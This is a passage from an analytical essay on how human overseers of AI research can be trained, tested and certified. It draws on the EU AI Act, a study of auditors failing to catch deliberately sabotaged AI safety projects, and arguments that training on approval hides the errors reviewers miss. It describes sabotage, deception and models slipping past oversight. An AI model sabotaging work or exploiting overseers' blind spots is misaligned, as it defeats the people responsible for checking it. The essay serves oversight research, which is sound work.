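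- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The understanding in the first item concerns what the system can and can't do, not each step of its reasoning. Someone could get much of it from a good record of the system's successes and failures. Article 14 also doesn't require overseers to explain why they override an output, so it doesn't rule out stopping a system on a hunch.

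The Act requires more when someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant would be unlikely to accept "it felt wrong" as an explanation.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the final amendments took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they moved the start date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date is August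 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An AI system that writes proofs or research code would not normally count as high-risk in either category, so Article 14 would not set a standard for the people who oversee it.

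## How an overseer's intuition could be trained and tested

If an overseer's unexplained doubts can stop work for a closer look, someone has to find out whose doubts justify stopping and whether practice can make those doubts more reliable. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and practice with prompt feedback, apply here. Overseeing AI also requires that the cues keep their meaning when developers replace the model, and that developers not train the model to produce whatever the overseer approves.

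### Whether AI work contains usable cues

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far. One researcher carried out ten small AI safety projects honestly, then redid most of them with deliberate flaws that led to a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people did 104 audits of these projects. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, a detailed log of the work, AI assistants and as much computing power as they wanted. They knew there was a 50 percent chance of sabotage.

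Given one sabotaged project and one honest one, the auditors rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 percent of the time. With so few projects, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. A rate of 59 percent corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.3, far below that of the radiologists who glimpsed mammograms. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 percent of the cases where they could have. Their probability estimates had a slightly higher average squared error than if they had answered "50 percent" every time.

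The records may still have contained useful cues. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 74 and 73 percent on the same comparison without running any experiments. Their lead over the auditors could be due to chance, but if it is real, the records contained cues that the auditors missed. The models' scores would then be better evidence about the cues than the auditors' scores, because people can fail even where good cues exist.

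Some cues that seem useful, such as a surprising result, are probably weak grounds for suspicion, because honest research often surprises experts too. When researchers predicted the results of six of the honest projects in advance, they were fully right only about 40 percent of the time.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing what ought to be there, so a checklist may help more than trained intuition.

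People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) than when it was right (17 percent). A test of overseers should therefore score both whether they have doubts and what they do about them.

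### Where feedback could come from

Shenoy's auditors learned the truth after every audit but showed no clear improvement. However, none of them did more than ten, while professional chick sexers sorted about a million birds a year. *Learning to Trust* (2026) is more encouraging. Over repeated trials, people learned how much to trust an AI system's stated confidence, even when the researchers had reversed it so that high confidence was a bad sign. A single number is a much simpler cue than anything in a research project, so overseers might need hundreds of audits to learn as much.

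Planted errors are the easiest way to provide that much practice, and other professions already use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that US airport security staff see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner already knows. The paper recommends that AI companies test their human reviewers the same way, and says that no company has published such a test.

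Reviewers who suspect they are being tested may take more care than usual, so their scores are likely to be too high. The scores also depend on which errors the testers think of and how subtle they make them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers than of the subtle ones. A person who trained on blatant errors could easily seem more skilled than they are.

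Overseers could practice on problems whose answers arrive later, so that nobody has to invent errors for them to find. An AI system could attempt a question that researchers answered after its training data ended, and the overseer could judge its work before seeing the published result. But a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, and an overseer who learns only that the answer was right may learn to accept such reasoning. In everyday work, companies would see outcomes mainly for the work they decided to use, much as admissions officers see only how accepted students do.

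Machine-checked proofs give the fastest and most certain feedback. An overseer could guess whether each proof will pass, run the checker, and do this thousands of times a year. But people need intuition least for proofs that a machine can check, and skill at judging proofs may not help with judging experiments. An overseer also couldn't read all of the work behind a major result. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them.

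Overseers could also practise on weaker models, whose mistakes experts can still find, before moving on to stronger ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that success with weaker models would carry over to stronger ones. Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, which makes them easier to catch than a more capable model might be. If an overseer's accuracy held up through several generations of models, that would be some reason for optimism, but it would still be untested on the first generation whose work nobody can check.

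### When the model changes or learns what the overseer likes

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have made it up. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a tidy and consistent report is good evidence only if the model that wrote it could not easily have written one like it about unsound work.

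A new model can therefore make an overseer's skill obsolete even if its reports look the same as the old model's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises a similar problem, noting that developers are actively trying to give models many of the abilities that would undermine the safety case. It recommends that a safety case state what behaviour would make it invalid. An overseer's certificate could likewise state when it lapses, for example whenever a panel of reviewers misses more flaws in a new model's work than in the old one's.

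Training on human approval could make oversight less reliable even if the model is not deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the overseer catches 90. Training on these rejections eliminates 81 of the 90, but none of the ten that the overseer missed. The model now makes only 19 errors, but the overseer misses ten of them. Their miss rate has risen from 10 percent to 53 percent, although they judge exactly as before.

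Companies could keep an overseer's verdicts out of training. That would help, but developers would probably still abandon methods whose results the overseer kept rejecting. This would also select for results the overseer accepts, only more slowly.

### What a perfect score on 300 cases is worth

Suppose an overseer judges a mixture of sound and flawed work and rejects all 300 of the flawed pieces. If their true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of catching all 300 would be

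0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

An overseer who misses 1 percent of flawed cases has just under a 5 percent chance of catching 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 supports a miss rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after n flawed cases without a miss is 3/n. Thirty cases therefore support a miss rate below about 10 percent, and 3,000 are needed to support one below about 0.1 percent. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

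The sound pieces matter because an overseer who rejected everything would also catch every flaw. Even a good overseer would usually fall short of a perfect score, since someone with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent would get one only 22 percent of the time. Weaker overseers can also get perfect scores by luck. If 100 people with true miss rates of 1 percent took the test, about five would do so, and a company that certified those five would overestimate them.

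The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If the testers made ten variations on each of 30 flaws, an overseer who had learned to spot those 30 flaws might catch all 300, and the evidence would be closer to what 30 independent cases provide.

Above all, the result applies only to cases like those in the test. An overseer may be unable to detect a kind of flaw that is too rare to appear in the test. If a later model makes mostly that kind of mistake, the overseer will miss most of the model's errors despite having been certified as "below 1 percent". In Shenoy's study, neither people nor AI systems identified any of the flaws in the attacks that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to catch. There were only two distinct attacks of this kind, but they show that an average detection rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack.

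Rare flaws also make it hard to collect natural examples for a test. If one piece of work in 1,000 is flawed, finding 300 examples means reviewing about 300,000 pieces. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. At that rate, reviewing 300,000 pieces would take about 115 years, so any practical test must use planted flaws.

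False alarms also swamp the real ones. Take an overseer who misses 1 percent of flawed pieces and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones:

| Out of 100,000 pieces | Flawed (100) | Sound (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 99 | 4,995 |
| Accepted | 1 | 94,905 |

This is excellent performance, but only about 2 percent of the rejections are justified, and colleagues might soon stop taking them seriously. Shenoy's auditors would do far worse. Even if one project in 100 were sabotaged, only 1.6 percent of the projects they flagged would actually be sabotaged.

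New models make certification harder still. At 90 minutes a case, a test with 300 flawed pieces and 300 sound ones would take one person more than 22 working weeks. If the company replaced its model every four months, the new model would arrive before the overseer finished the test. A retest with 29 flawed pieces would take about a week, plus time for some sound ones, and a perfect score would support the claim that the overseer misses fewer than 10 percent of flawed pieces. The retest would reveal a collapse in skill, but an overseer whose miss rate had risen from 1 percent to 3 percent would still get a perfect score about four times in ten.

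### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people understand the AI-driven research they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and call in its team at short notice for a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. Team members can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

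For every important question about the design, the code and how the team worked, at least one person must show thorough understanding. The standard for findings is lower, and nobody has to explain a model's inner workings if nobody in the field understands them. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

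Auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues anticipate several objections. Teams might cram for the meeting, so they get little notice of it. Auditors who depend on the company for income might be lenient, so an outside body should appoint them. To avoid scapegoating, the team is responsible as a group and nobody faces discipline for a failure.

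No AI company has tried these audits, so no one knows whether teams that pass catch more flaws than teams that fail. Overseers with excellent judgment would probably fail if they couldn't explain it, and eloquent overseers might pass despite poor judgment. A pilot could largely answer the question by giving both kinds of team work with planted flaws and counting how many each finds.

### Research that rests on judgment

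Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith divides it by how people can check it, and he is more optimistic about some kinds than others. One kind aims to improve a measurable score. Another resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. The third, which he calls conceptual research, includes arguments about which future dangers matter most. People can evaluate this kind only by thinking and arguing about it, and he thinks their record at doing so is weak.

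His plan is to automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system and see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. Researchers could test an overseer's intuition in the same ways.

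Anthropic has since reported evidence for the first step. Its AI agents developed methods for correcting ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and the best method for correcting deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Some of the agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. These successes are on measurable problems, which Carlsmith had expected to be easier.

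A reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected on the forum LessWrong that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. According to the essay, scientists do have to interpret their results, but rival interpretations usually make further predictions that someone can test.

Bowkis and colleagues think this correction could come too late. In physics, a wrong theory eventually fails an experiment. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, the event that proves them wrong might be a disaster. They also point out that an overseer could judge every study correctly and still misjudge what the studies show together. Suppose ten studies each support the system's safety, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, it is almost impossible for all ten to mislead. But if all ten rely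 on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there is at least a 5 percent chance that they all mislead. An overseer's record on single studies would not show whether they notice shared assumptions like this.

These objections matter less if overseers only raise doubts and leave approval to other checks.

### Using AI to check an overseer's hunches

In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every figure in a brief takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every brief therefore saves time only if more than 4.5 percent of them (27/600) contain an error.

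Suppose only 2 percent of briefs contain an error, and an overseer feels uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty briefs and 20 percent of the sound ones. These rates give a d-prime of about 1.1, close to that of the radiologists' first impressions. About 5.8 percent of the briefs that worry the overseer contain an error, so fully checking those is worthwhile even though checking every brief is not.

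AI systems could do many of these checks. In Shenoy's study, they found some flaws that every person missed, and people found one that every AI system missed. Pooling several short human audits also seemed better than doing one long audit. Three pooled 30-minute audits scored 39 percent for identifying the most important flaws, compared with 25 percent for one 90-minute audit. But the pooled score assumes that someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

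AI can also suggest which outputs people should check. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), reviewers had time to check 20 percent of an AI system's outputs. When the system's own confidence determined which ones they checked, 36 percent of the outputs that needed correcting went unreviewed. When a separate estimate of whether the system knew the answer determined the selection instead, the share fell to 29 percent.

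*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help human judges who have already seen the output of an AI system they know is usually right. Overseers should therefore record their doubts before they see the AI's opinion. If an overseer tells an AI system that "something is wrong here", it might also invent a plausible fault to agree with the overseer. It would be safer to give the system several pieces, including the suspicious one, without saying which one caused the doubt.

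A pessimist can answer that people and AI systems may share blind spots. In Shenoy's study, the human and AI audits combined failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 planted flaws. A checker closely related to the model that did the work may make the same mistakes, and an untrustworthy checker could approve work that should have been stopped.

Companies could test an AI checker far more thoroughly than they could test a person. The checker could work through thousands of planted flaws in the time a person needs for a few dozen, so a company could repeat the test with every new model. That would remove the problem of the 22-week examination, but the checker's score would still apply only to flaws like those someone had thought to plant.
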